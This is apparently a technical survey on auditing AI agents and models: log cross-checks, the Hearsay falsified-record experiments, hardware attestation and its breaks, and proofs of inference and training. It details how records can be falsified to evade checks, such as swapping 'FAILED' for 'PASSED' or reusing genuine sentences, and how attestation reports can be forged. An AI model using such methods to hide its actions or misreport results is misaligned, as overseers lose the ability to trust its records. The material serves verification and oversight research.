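Suppose the firm hands over the agent's signed, hash-chained log, and every signature and link is valid. The log lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses, but the gateway's log shows four from the agent's account.

The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that its logging didn't cover, or its log may have dropped the entry. The firm could also have deleted the entry and rebuilt the chain, since no outsider held a tree head. Or a person may have sent the email from the same account.

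The authorization server has no grant for the fourth email, but that doesn't establish another violation. The claim covers only emails that the agent sent, and the gateway's log shows which account sent an email but not who was using the account. Zhao's verdict on this email is "undecidable" until another record shows who sent it. If the gateway also logged which program had connected to it, that might be enough.

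The auditor has to compare the two logs in both directions, because each direction reveals different problems:

| Agent's log | Gateway's log | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Delivery | The email went out, and the auditor can look for its grant |
| No entry | Delivery | The agent's log is incomplete, or someone else used the account |
| Entry | No delivery | The email failed, the entry is false, or the email bypassed the gateway |
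| No entry | No delivery | Nobody sent an email, or one left without either log recording it |

The last row is the difficult one because the auditor has nothing to compare. One way to estimate how often the gateway misses emails is to have the agent send test emails and count how many appear in the gateway's log. If the agent sends 300 and all of them appear, the rule of three puts the rate of missed emails below about 1%, so nearly 100 could still be missing in a month with 10,000 emails. The test also covers only emails that go through the gateway, so the firm has to show separately, for example from its network settings, that the agent can't send email any other way.

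### An experiment with false records

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested similar ideas on real coding agents. The software that connects a model to its tools, called a *harness*, usually also writes the record of each run. Of the 16 harnesses examined, none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept only a log they wrote themselves. Language models from two companies reached these verdicts by reading the source code, and they agreed on 15 of the 16. People rechecked a sample of the wider audit, but the sample did not include this finding.

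Dai and colleagues tested whether a hash chain over a record can expose a dishonest writer by making a coding tool called aider falsify its record while it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a false statement that all the tests had passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs because it protected whatever aider had written.

#### Can a careful reader tell?

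The experimenters also took 115 genuine records from five harnesses and made an altered copy of each, with one passage removed, changed or added. They refined the alterations until a model that saw both versions side by side could not reliably pick the altered one. Three models and a panel of people then judged the versions one at a time.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
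|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but only by flagging many clean records too. Claude raised the fewest false alarms but missed half of the alterations, so a clean result from Claude is only weak evidence that a record is unaltered. If an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that someone altered a record, then by Bayes' rule a clean result from Claude lowers that chance to about 6%, and one from Gemini lowers it to about 3%.

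Removed passages were especially hard to detect. Claude flagged 66% of the records with an added passage but only 39% of those with a passage removed. When Dai and colleagues prompted it directly to judge whether aider's records were faithful, it flagged as possibly unfaithful 7 of the 14 that lacked a reply and 5 of 13 honest ones, a difference too small to be useful. It flagged all 14 records with the false statement about the tests.

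The models were good at other uses of the records. In 91% of runs, Claude correctly identified the software fault the agent had been working on. But all three models overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their evidence that came from sources other than the agent's own words. A reader can therefore describe a run accurately but misjudge how well the record supports that description.

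#### Comparing the record with an outside ledger

A harness has to communicate with the model and act on the computer, so Dai and colleagues had separate software keep a ledger of every message to and from the model, every process that started, and every file that changed. One mechanical check then looked for passages in the ledger that were missing from the harness's record, and another looked for passages in the record that had no match in the ledger. On aider's 28 false records, the checks found every omission and every invented statement.

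A harder test used 84 new runs of three harnesses with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The experimenters committed their comparison rules to the project's repository before the first run, to avoid adjusting the rules to fit the results. The checks also had no access to the unaltered copy of each record. They caught 64 of 66 alterations, including 29 of the 30 removed passages. The check for added or changed text raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records.

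If the auditor who started with a 10% estimate of the chance of an alteration used this method and found nothing, that estimate would fall to about 0.3%. The checks raised no false alarms in 84 records, which is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6% by the rule of three. When Dai and colleagues compared 199 clean records with ledgers from different tasks, the checks flagged every one, so they were not simply too lenient to raise an alarm. The researchers later added two more harnesses under the same rules, and the checks caught 52 of 56 alterations with no false alarms on 56 clean records.

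In the 84-run test, the checks missed one changed passage, which replaced "FAILED" with "PASSED" in the last test output of a run. The harness never sends that output back to the model, so the ledger of messages had no copy to compare it with. A developer who wanted to hide a failure might choose to change this output.

Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add false passages that the checks would miss. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence succeeded, because the check tested only whether the sentence appeared in the ledger. For example, a true report that the tests passed could reappear later in the run, after a change had broken them. The researchers then limited how often a record could reuse one message. The revised check caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean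 records from one harness, where the original check had flagged none.

#### Gaps that nobody planted

The ledger also revealed omissions in the records of SWE-agent, a widely used harness that Dai and colleagues had not modified. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected them and returned a message requesting a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the message. It also left out replies it rejected because a call contained an argument it didn't accept. In the runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the records, affecting 19 of 28 runs.

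Nothing in these records was false, and a reader had no sign that anything was missing. A refused call has no effect, but the attempt may still matter. If an agent tried to delete a customer's files and the harness refused the call for an unrelated reason, an auditor would want to know.

The check for omissions flagged 15 of the 19 incomplete records, or 79%. It had caught 97% of the removals the experimenters made themselves, so the planted examples somewhat overstated its chance of detecting real gaps. Across 365 unaltered records from all five harnesses, the checks found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent.

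### What a second record can miss

A second record is useless for events that bypass it. In the 84-run test, Dai and colleagues put each harness in an isolated network that could reach the outside only through the logging software, and no other outside connection succeeded. Few companies confine their agents this tightly. An agent that can post to a website can leak a document without using the mail gateway, and a developer could run another copy of the agent on an unrecorded machine or train a model in an undeclared data center. Even large developers can leave such gaps. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported gaps in what OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents covered.

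Two records can also agree because both received the same false information. Dai and colleagues modified a harness to change failed test results to passes before they reached the model or the ledger's record of messages. The other half of the ledger logged each process's exit code, which shows whether the process succeeded or failed. This log exposed all 11 runs in which the harness changed a failure to a pass, and raised no alarm on 14 honest runs.

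#### Collusion between the writers

At Zhao's firm, other teams run the authorization server and the mail gateway. Their logs are good evidence even if the agent or the team that operates it is dishonest. But the firm's management controls all three systems and could order staff to delete the same email from each log. An outsider who distrusts the whole firm needs a record from a party that the firm does not control.

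The company that supplies the model may have its own record of the model calls. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from their 84 runs, and each matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned only 426 of 584 copies. These copies also help only when the provider is independent of the party under audit, which it isn't when an AI company makes a claim about its own agents running on its own models.

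Evidence can also come from whoever receives the agent's messages. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that a service contacted by an agent sign a receipt, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and add it to a public log. Neither the agent nor its operator can forge these receipts. However, an auditor would need the owner to decrypt them, and services that don't take part issue none. A recipient who wanted to keep a leak secret would have no reason to issue one.

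#### Shared accounts, privacy and storage

Shared accounts are easier to fix than collusion. If the agent at the firm had its own account, which no person could use, the gateway's log would show whether it had sent the fourth email. Separate accounts would also help where people share a login for approvals, because a grant can identify only the account that approved it.

An independent record is a second copy of information that may be private. Zhao recommends that the second writer keep only the fields the decision rule needs, and limit who can read them and for how long. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of each entry and lets the owner reveal entries one at a time.

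Removing too much from a log makes it useless as evidence. Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a field the log never stores, adding other entries cannot settle whether the agent complied. For example, if a gateway dropped recipients' addresses to protect their privacy, an auditor could not tell from the log whether an email went to the approved person. Storing a salted hash of the address would still allow that check, provided the auditor later received the salt.

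The extra records have required modest additional storage and time in the measurements so far. Dai and colleagues calculated that their ledger needed to hold 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked. In practice it held 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the ledger kept each version. Routing a model call through the logging software added about a millisecond. In a separate test, Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for software that checks and records each action before the agent takes it.

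The owner also has to keep both records long enough for someone to compare them. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the EU AI Act, gives six months as the minimum period for keeping logs under Article 19. If the firm deleted its March logs after six months, an auditor arriving in November could no longer check the claim about the March emails.

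## Hardware attestation of which software and model ran

A complete record of an agent's actions can still list the wrong model. An operator might swap the promised model for a cheaper one, or turn off a safety filter, while the logging software keeps recording the old model's name. In *remote attestation*, the hardware beneath that software provides evidence by signing a report of what the machine loaded.

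An attestation report usually covers a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner. The owner can start and stop the program but isn't supposed to be able to read its memory or change its code. Intel, AMD and Amazon Web Services offer versions that protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

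### From start-up to signed report

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, describe a start-up process in which each piece of software hashes the next one before running it. These hashes are called *measurements*. For a server that runs an AI model, attestation could work as follows:

1. **Measurement.** Code built permanently into the machine hashes the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system. The bootloader hashes the operating system, which hashes the AI software and the model.
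2. **Storage.** The hardware combines each hash with the previous ones in a register that software can add to but not overwrite.
3. **Challenge.** The verifier sends a new random number.
4. **Report.** The hardware signs the register's value and the random number with a private key that software can't read.
5. **Chain to the manufacturer.** The verifier checks the signature, then checks a certificate in which the manufacturer vouches for the key.
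6. **Comparison.** The verifier compares the register's value with a published list of approved values.

The register works like a hash chain. With three components and a starting value of 0:

```
value 1 = hash(0 + hash(bootloader))
value 2 = hash(value 1 + hash(operating system))
value 3 = hash(value 2 + hash(model))
```

Even if a tampered bootloader supplied a false hash for the operating system, the final register value would still be wrong, because the bootloader's own hash was recorded there before it ran.

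The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old report. The hardware can also sign an output's hash to tie the report to that output. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) tested this on an emulated security chip. The verifier accepted a genuine report and detected a changed model measurement, a replayed report and a forged output. The chip and the model's hash were both stand-ins, so the test shows that the protocol works, but not that any real hardware is secure. Sokolov also notes that some deployments measure only the start-up software, so their reports can't show which model ran.

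### Why the code must be open to inspection

A matching measurement shows that the machine loaded an approved program, but not what the program does. A program that secretly copied every prompt to another server would pass attestation if its hash was on the approved list.

Someone independent therefore has to read the source code and confirm that the measured program came from it. The usual method is to rebuild the program from the source and compare hashes. This requires a *reproducible build*, in which the same source always produces an identical file. Many ordinary builds include details such as the compilation time, which change the hash. Without a reproducible build, a company could publish harmless source code and run something else.

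Apple uses hardware attestation in Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company publishes the measurements of all the service's code in a tamper-evident log. Before sending a request, the user's device checks the servers' attestations and encrypts the request so that only servers running listed software can read it. This also helps with completeness, because Apple can't quietly send some requests to an unlisted program.

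Apple publishes the compiled software for every production release but the source code for only some security-critical parts. Researchers must examine the rest in compiled form, which is slower and harder. Apple also gives itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so devices may accept a release before outsiders can inspect it. The log entry is still useful because Apple can't later remove it unnoticed.

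Apple encourages inspection by letting researchers run the server software on their own Macs and offering rewards of up to $1 million, according to its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. In Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), a researcher describes using these tools to find a flaw that undermined the service's privacy guarantees, and earning $150,000 for it. Attestation alone could not have revealed the flaw, because the flawed software was the approved version.

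### Attestable Audits

This kind of attestation can show which model a user is talking to, but not how well that model did on a safety test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that links a model's test results to the model the user is talking to. The protocol also lets a developer keep its model secret from the auditor, and an auditor keep the test questions secret from the developer, who might otherwise train the model on them.

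The audit takes place in an *enclave*, AWS's name for its trusted execution environment:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and questions.
2. The enclave starts from a published software image and generates a pair of keys. The hardware signs a report containing the image's measurement and the enclave's public key.
3. The developer and the auditor check the report. The developer then encrypts the model for that key, and the auditor encrypts the tests.
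4. The enclave decrypts and hashes both, runs the tests and produces a single overall score.
5. The hardware signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the tests to the score, and the statement goes into a public log.

The public key has to be in the signed report. Otherwise the machine's operator could show the developer a genuine enclave's report alongside the operator's own key, and then decrypt the model.

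When the model is in use, another enclave fetches the signed score from the log. The developer loads the model into this enclave, which stops if the model's hash differs from the tested model's hash. A user then sends an encrypted prompt and gets back an answer with a signed statement that links the prompt, the answer, the model and the score. If the answer is dangerous, the user can prove to a regulator that a model with a good score produced it.

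The protocol has an optional step for models too large for the enclave. The enclave *quantizes* the model, which means storing its numbers less precisely to make it smaller, and the hardware attests that the small version came from the large one. The developer can then have the small version tested and deploy the large one. The attestation doesn't prove that the two behave alike, so the test score is direct evidence only about the small version.

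#### The prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, in a compressed 4-bit form. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarization and responses to toxic prompts. For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model on an ordinary processor (CPU) and a 16-bit version on a graphics processor (GPU), the chip companies normally use for AI. Speed and cost are measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

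| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 CPU cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary CPU, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| GPU | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave was only about 10% slower than the same number of ordinary cores. It cost 2.2 times as much, mainly because it needed a larger rented machine, at $0.38 an hour instead of $0.19. Using a CPU instead of a GPU slowed the work far more than the enclave did. At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU.

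Schnabl and colleagues report that the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that figure matches the ratio between an ordinary CPU ($2.61) and the GPU ($0.12). By their prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. They attribute the GPU's higher accuracy to greater numerical precision and a different limit on the length of text the model could handle, so attestation did not cause the difference.

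### Overheads on current GPUs

Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on GPUs with built-in protection to have an overhead as small as five times. Newer chips have far lower overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same workloads with protection on and off on one machine with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. An Intel trusted execution environment protected the CPU, and NVIDIA's protected the GPUs and the connections between them.

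| Workload | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, well configured | Under 1% |
| Running a model on four GPUs, well configured | About 1.5% |
| Running a model on eight GPUs, well configured | About 3% |
| Running a model with unsuitable software or settings | 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

With hardware protection on, calculations on the GPU run at almost full speed. Most of the slowdown comes from communication, because the hardware has to encrypt data passing between the CPU and the GPUs and between GPUs. Each instruction to start a piece of work on a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, and a model may need hundreds of these instructions for every step of its output. In a synthetic test with 181 instructions per step, protection made each step 2.4 times as long. When the software recorded the whole sequence once and submitted it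 as a unit, the step took only 4% longer.

Protecting training adds more overhead because the GPUs exchange more data. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the time needed for attestation or for starting the protected machine, and they assumed the machine was secure. Still, overhead is no longer a strong reason to avoid attestation when running models. The technology is also spreading to other AI chips. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported in November 2026 that Google had paired a version of its own AI chip with AMD processors to provide this protection.

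### What a valid report leaves open

The measurements describe the software at the moment it was loaded. If an attacker later exploits a bug to take control of the running program, a new report may contain the same measurements. Apple reduces this risk by preventing its servers from loading new code after start-up and by leaving out tools for remote control. Schnabl and colleagues propose restarting an enclave for each user, which limits how long a break-in can last.

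Attestation also can't improve a weak test. A test with badly chosen questions would receive an equally valid signature. If an enclave runs 500 prompts and finds no failures, the hardware can prove that this happened, but by the rule of three the failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as about 0.6%.

A developer could still audit many versions of a model and publish only the best score, unless every run leaves an entry in the public log. Schnabl and colleagues' threat model excludes denial-of-service attacks, so their protocol doesn't guarantee that an unfavorable result reaches the log. Whoever runs the machine could disconnect it before it sends the result. As with unopened commitments, the auditor could register each audit in advance and count a missing result as a failure.

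Attestation covers a program's output but not the truth of its input. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that fetches a weather report. A trusted computer can show which website the report came from, but not whether the report is accurate.

Finally, the verifier has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. A manufacturer that kept copies of its signing keys, or designed the chip badly, could make every report worthless. In the prototype, AWS supplied the hardware and ran the machines. If Amazon used this system to attest to one of its own AI models, it would control the source of the evidence. Apple is in a similar position with the original Private Cloud Compute, for which it made the chips, wrote the software and ran the data centers.

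Using hardware from several manufacturers reduces this dependence. In 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centers, with Intel CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, any component that could leak user data if compromised needs attestation from at least two independent manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on different companies' hardware, so that each verifier can choose which to trust. But every extra system holds a copy of the model and the tests, so a flaw in any one system could leak both.

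### TEE.fail and provers who own the machine

Schnabl and colleagues relied on encrypted memory to stop attackers with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that this protection could fail on current server chips. They attached a device to a server's memory and used it to extract an attestation-signing key from an Intel machine that counted as fully trusted. With the key, they could produce valid-looking reports for software running with no protection. The equipment cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of such a set-up at around $170,000.

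The attack also extracted keys from a protected virtual machine on an AMD processor and undermined attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs. NVIDIA's system relies on the CPU's report to show that a GPU belongs to a protected machine. The researchers could forge that report and thereby present another computer's GPU attestation as their own.

Intel and AMD both replied that they don't design these products to withstand such physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restates this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives it as the reason for planning no fix. The security expert Bruce Schneier disagrees, arguing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly the threat these systems are supposed to guard against. A software update can't solve the problem, because the weakness is in how the processor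 encrypts its memory. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't currently realistic.

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a hospital that rents protected machines from a large cloud company. The hospital mainly fears hackers and other customers, and it can rely on the cloud company's guards and locked doors to keep them away from the hardware. But a developer that attests to its own conduct from its own data center has physical access to the machines it is suspected of misusing. It could extract a key from one machine in private and use it to sign false reports about others, so a valid report from that developer is not evidence of honesty. The manufacturer could revoke the key only if it learned that the key had been extracted.

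In 2026, Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, a software-only attack that could let a malicious cloud host forge attestation reports on AMD systems. It worked every time in the researchers' tests.

#### Controlling access to the hardware

Chuang and colleagues describe two responses that blockchain projects using this hardware have already begun. Users can require proof that a machine is in a secure cloud data center, or accept reports only from a list of individual processors known to be in safe places. *TEE Anchor* similarly proposes that the organization holding a machine endorse it. These measures help a verifier who trusts whoever holds the hardware. A regulator checking a developer's own data center would need someone other than the developer to control access to the machines, or at least to inspect and seal them.

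Apple, for example, takes high-resolution images of the components in each of its own servers before sealing the server and activating a switch that detects tampering. Staff check the server again when it reaches the data center, while an observer from outside Apple monitors the process. Apple has also commissioned an independent examination of its controls over how servers are prepared for the service.

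Apple's system also limits what an attacker could gain by compromising one server. Devices encrypt each request for only a small group of servers, and a relay run by an outside company hides where it came from, so the attacker could read only a small portion of requests and couldn't choose whose. These limits protect users' privacy, but they wouldn't stop a developer from forging a report about which model it ran. Cryptographic proofs of the computation wouldn't rely on the hardware, but Schnabl and colleagues say they are orders of magnitude slower.

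## Checking a claimed computation: outputs and training

A verifier who doesn't trust the developer's hardware can check the computation itself, with a mathematical proof or by repeating part of the work. Both methods are easier for a model's outputs than for its training, which takes far more computation.

### Proving an answer without revealing the model

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a language model, the statement is that a particular set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) turns a given prompt into a given result. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) presents a system for proving such statements about models with up to 13 billion weights. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, and each proof then shows that the committed weights produced the result.

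Most of a model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, and a verifier can check a product without redoing it. Suppose the prover claims that C is the product of A and B. The verifier picks a column of random numbers, *r*, and checks that:

```
C × r = A × (B × r)
```

If even one entry of C is wrong, the two sides almost certainly differ. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, this check takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion for the full product. zkLLM uses a more elaborate method, the *sumcheck protocol*, which also relies on random numbers but doesn't require the verifier to see the matrices. The prover returns a few values, and the verifier checks them against the commitment.

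Steps such as exponentials need another method because they aren't sums or products. The prover shows that each input and its output appear together in a public table. A table of every possible input would be too large, so zkLLM uses the fact that e^(a+b) = e^a × e^b. It splits each input into five segments and looks each one up in a table of 65,536 entries.

zkLLM took 620 seconds on an A100, a data-center GPU, to prove one pass of Meta's Llama-2-7B over a text of 2,048 tokens. Committing to the model took another 531 seconds, but the developer has to do this only once. The proof was only 183 kB, and verifying it took 2.36 seconds. Proving is slow because it adds compute-heavy cryptographic operations to every elementary step of the model's work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical overhead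 at 1,000 times or more.

#### What the proof is attached to

A valid proof of a model's output can still be attached to the wrong request. In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied proofs for reward models, which score other models' answers and are often used in training. They changed the details around an ordinary proof, such as which request it answered, and the proof remained valid after all six kinds of change they tried. Their own system ties each proof to the request, the committed weights and the numerical settings, and it rejected every such change in their tests. For models with 1 to 8 billion weights, producing the evidence took 50 to 206 seconds and checking it took 2 to 5 seconds.

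These proofs also cover a slightly different model from the one in normal use, because the cryptography works with whole numbers and the prover has to round the weights. Rounding barely affected how well Llama-2-7B predicted text in zkLLM's tests. In Liao and colleagues' tests, however, the rounded reward model ranked pairs of answers the same way as the original in 93.5% to 99% of cases. A valid proof could therefore support a ranking that the original model would have reversed.

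#### One proof per layer

Language models process text in layers, and each layer needs only its own weights and the previous layer's output. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer's computation separately and links the proofs with a hash chain, so each layer's output must be the next layer's input. Splitting the work reduces the memory needed and lets several machines work on the proofs for one answer. For a 12-layer model, the proofs total about 83 KB.

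Wang's system is far from the scale of Llama-2-7B. The largest complete layer that Wang measured had a width of 128 values per token and took 94 seconds to prove on a CPU. GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 124 million weights, has a width of 768. Wang projects that proving it on a GPU would take about 68 seconds per layer, or 14 minutes for all 12 layers in sequence.

An auditor with little time could check only some of the layers, and Wang offers a way to rank them by how much errors in each would matter. For GPT-2, the top half of the layers in this ranking accounted for 65% of the model's sensitivity to errors, compared with 54% for a random half. But a provider who knew the ranking could cheat in the layers the auditor skips, so Wang treats selective checking as a way to save effort and says that full security requires checking every layer.

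### Checking a random path

Anchuri and colleagues save much more time by checking only a small sample of the computation. Their method treats a model as a network of neurons, simple units that each compute one number from the previous layer's outputs.

1. **Model commitment.** The provider publishes the root of a Merkle tree of the model's weights.
2. **Answer commitment.** The provider runs the model on the prompt, builds another Merkle tree of the intermediate values, and sends its root with the answer.
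3. **Challenge.** The verifier picks a random neuron in the output layer, then a random neuron that feeds into it, and so on back to the prompt.
4. **Opening.** The provider reveals the values and weights needed to recompute each neuron on this path, with Merkle proofs for them.
5. **Check.** The verifier recomputes each neuron on the path.

The path has to run through the whole model because two related models often differ mainly in their later layers. If the check covered only one random neuron, that neuron could easily be in an early layer, where the wrong model would also pass.

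Anchuri and colleagues compared their method with zkLLM on Llama-2-7B:

| | zkLLM | Random path |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's time | 388.3 seconds | 5.8 milliseconds to commit |
| Verifier's time | 2.36 seconds | 12.44 milliseconds |
| Size of proof | 183 kB | About 3.4 MB |
| Weights stay secret | Yes | No |
| Errors covered | Any wrong step | Use of a substantially different model |

The 388.3 seconds comes from running zkLLM's public code on an RTX 3090, a consumer GPU. The proof size comes from the original paper, and the verification time appears to as well. The comparison is therefore approximate, but the nearly 67,000-fold difference in the provider's work is much too large to be explained by the mix of sources.

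The random path trades security for speed. The formal argument covers only a provider who runs another model and honestly commits to that model's intermediate values. In a test on 25 texts, the method distinguished Llama-2-7B from its chat version, whose weights are very similar. Attempts to forge intermediate values that would pass as the right model's failed in all of about 3.5 million path checks, but a better attack might succeed.

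A provider who changes only one neuron is much harder to catch. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 (0.02%) chance of including the altered neuron. By the spot-check formula, checking about 12,000 paths would give a 95% chance of catching the change. Anchuri and colleagues leave security against arbitrary cheating on language models as an open problem. Their method suits a customer who suspects a provider of routinely using a cheaper model, because each query is another chance to detect the substitution. It provides much weaker evidence that a single important answer is genuine.

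### Re-running a sample of answers

A verifier who has the weights can check answers by running the model again. This takes less computing time than producing the answers, because a model writes one token at a time but can read a finished text all at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain at three to five times. The verifier also needs to check only a random sample of the answers.

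The difficulty is that two honest runs rarely give exactly the same numbers. Computers round after each step, so the order of an addition affects the result. In standard double precision, for example:

```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6
```

Different GPUs and software add numbers in different orders, which can change how the results are rounded. Even on one machine, the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. These tiny rounding differences sometimes change which token the model picks, and every later token can then change too. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs, with all deliberate randomness turned off.

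Honest runs can differ slightly, so comparing their hashes is useless. The check has to accept these small differences but still catch a substituted model.

#### TOPLOC

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the numbers in the model's last layer before it picks a token. The largest numbers are the most stable, so the provider records the top 128 in 258 bytes once every 32 tokens. The verifier recomputes them and compares their exponents, which give a number's rough size, as 23 does in 6.02 × 10^23. The answer fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. The verifier also compares the remaining digits of the numbers whose exponents match.

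Honest runs on different GPUs and software produced at most 28 exponent mismatches. Using a different model produced at least 125, and adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67. The method therefore raised no false alarms and missed no substitutions in these tests. But Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after looking at some of these results, so error rates on new hardware or models could be higher.

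TOPLOC has trouble detecting smaller changes. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between 16-bit and 8-bit versions of a model, and they expect slight changes to prompts or weights to be hard to catch. A provider can also have a cheaper model write the answer, then run the promised model over the finished text to get valid numbers, because the check doesn't establish which model wrote the text, only that the promised model processed it.

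Ong and colleagues also estimate that zkLLM would take 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer and 18 days to validate it. These figures are far too high, because Ong and colleagues repeat the one-off commitment for every token and mistake proving time for validation time. In zkLLM's own results, one pass of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds to prove and under 4 seconds to verify.

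#### DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, checks how the model picked each token. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. The random numbers come from a *seed*, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. A verifier with the seed can repeat the choice and measure how far the provider's token fell short:

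```
margin = verifier's highest total − total for the provider's token
```

If both pick the same token, the margin is zero, as it was for more than 98% of tokens in honest runs. When rounding changes the choice, the two totals are usually close, so the margin is small. A substituted model produces larger margins more often, so the verifier averages the margins over many tokens.

A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed copies of the model's internal numbers, as TOPLOC does. It needs fewer tokens but can't show how the provider picked them. The table gives the approximate number of output tokens needed for reliable detection:

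| What the provider changed | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Stored the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 | 100–500 | 1–4 |
| Stored intermediate results in 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 | 4–20 |
| Used a different seed | 100–500 | Can't detect |

The researchers measured detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A verifier who checks 100 honest batches should therefore expect about one false alarm, and should retest before accusing anyone.

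The larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was harder to check. When the honest runs came from several kinds of hardware, the standard form of Token-DiFR couldn't reliably detect a small increase in the randomness of the output, but it could when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider.

Both methods require the weights, so customers can check publicly available models but not a company's secret one. Token-DiFR also requires the provider to share its seed. Customers can avoid this by requesting answers with the randomness turned off, but a dishonest provider could use the right model only for those requests.

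#### When two providers disagree

Anchuri and colleagues describe another protocol for a customer who asks two providers to run the same model and knows that at least one is honest. If the answers differ, the providers compare commitments to their intermediate values, repeatedly halving the range of steps until they find the first one where they disagree. This search takes about 20 rounds for a computation with a million steps. The customer then recomputes only the disputed step. Both providers need to run software that produces identical numbers, because otherwise the first disagreement could come from rounding rather than cheating.

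### Proof-of-learning

Training a model means making many small updates to its weights, each based on a batch of data. A developer could show how it produced the model by proving every update, but this takes a great deal of computation. University of Waterloo's *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning* reports that proving one update takes one minute for a network with 10 million weights. At that speed, proving 100,000 updates would take 69 days, and Llama-2-7B is 700 times as large. Sun and colleagues suggest that proofs of training may be impractical for large language models.

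Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed checking a record of the training instead:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights. Each saved copy is a *checkpoint*.
2. The developer also records which data it used between checkpoints, with the hashes of that data and the training settings.
3. The verifier picks some segments of the record, loads the checkpoint at the start of each one and repeats the updates.
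4. The verifier compares the result with the next checkpoint and accepts the segment if the difference is small enough to be rounding noise.

Jia and colleagues had the verifier check the segments of training where the weights changed most. They expected that someone who stole a finished model and invented a training history for it would need a few large jumps in the weights to connect the invented checkpoints.

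#### Spoofing the record

Later attacks showed that a forger can avoid such jumps. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, started from a finished model and invented the checkpoints leading to it. They then slightly altered the training data so that each batch would produce the required update. This took much less computation than training the model.

In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2023), some of whom helped invent the original method, found attacks that need less computation. One makes each training step so small that even an invented update falls within the check's allowance for rounding. They concluded that nobody can prove such a check secure without a better understanding of how training works.

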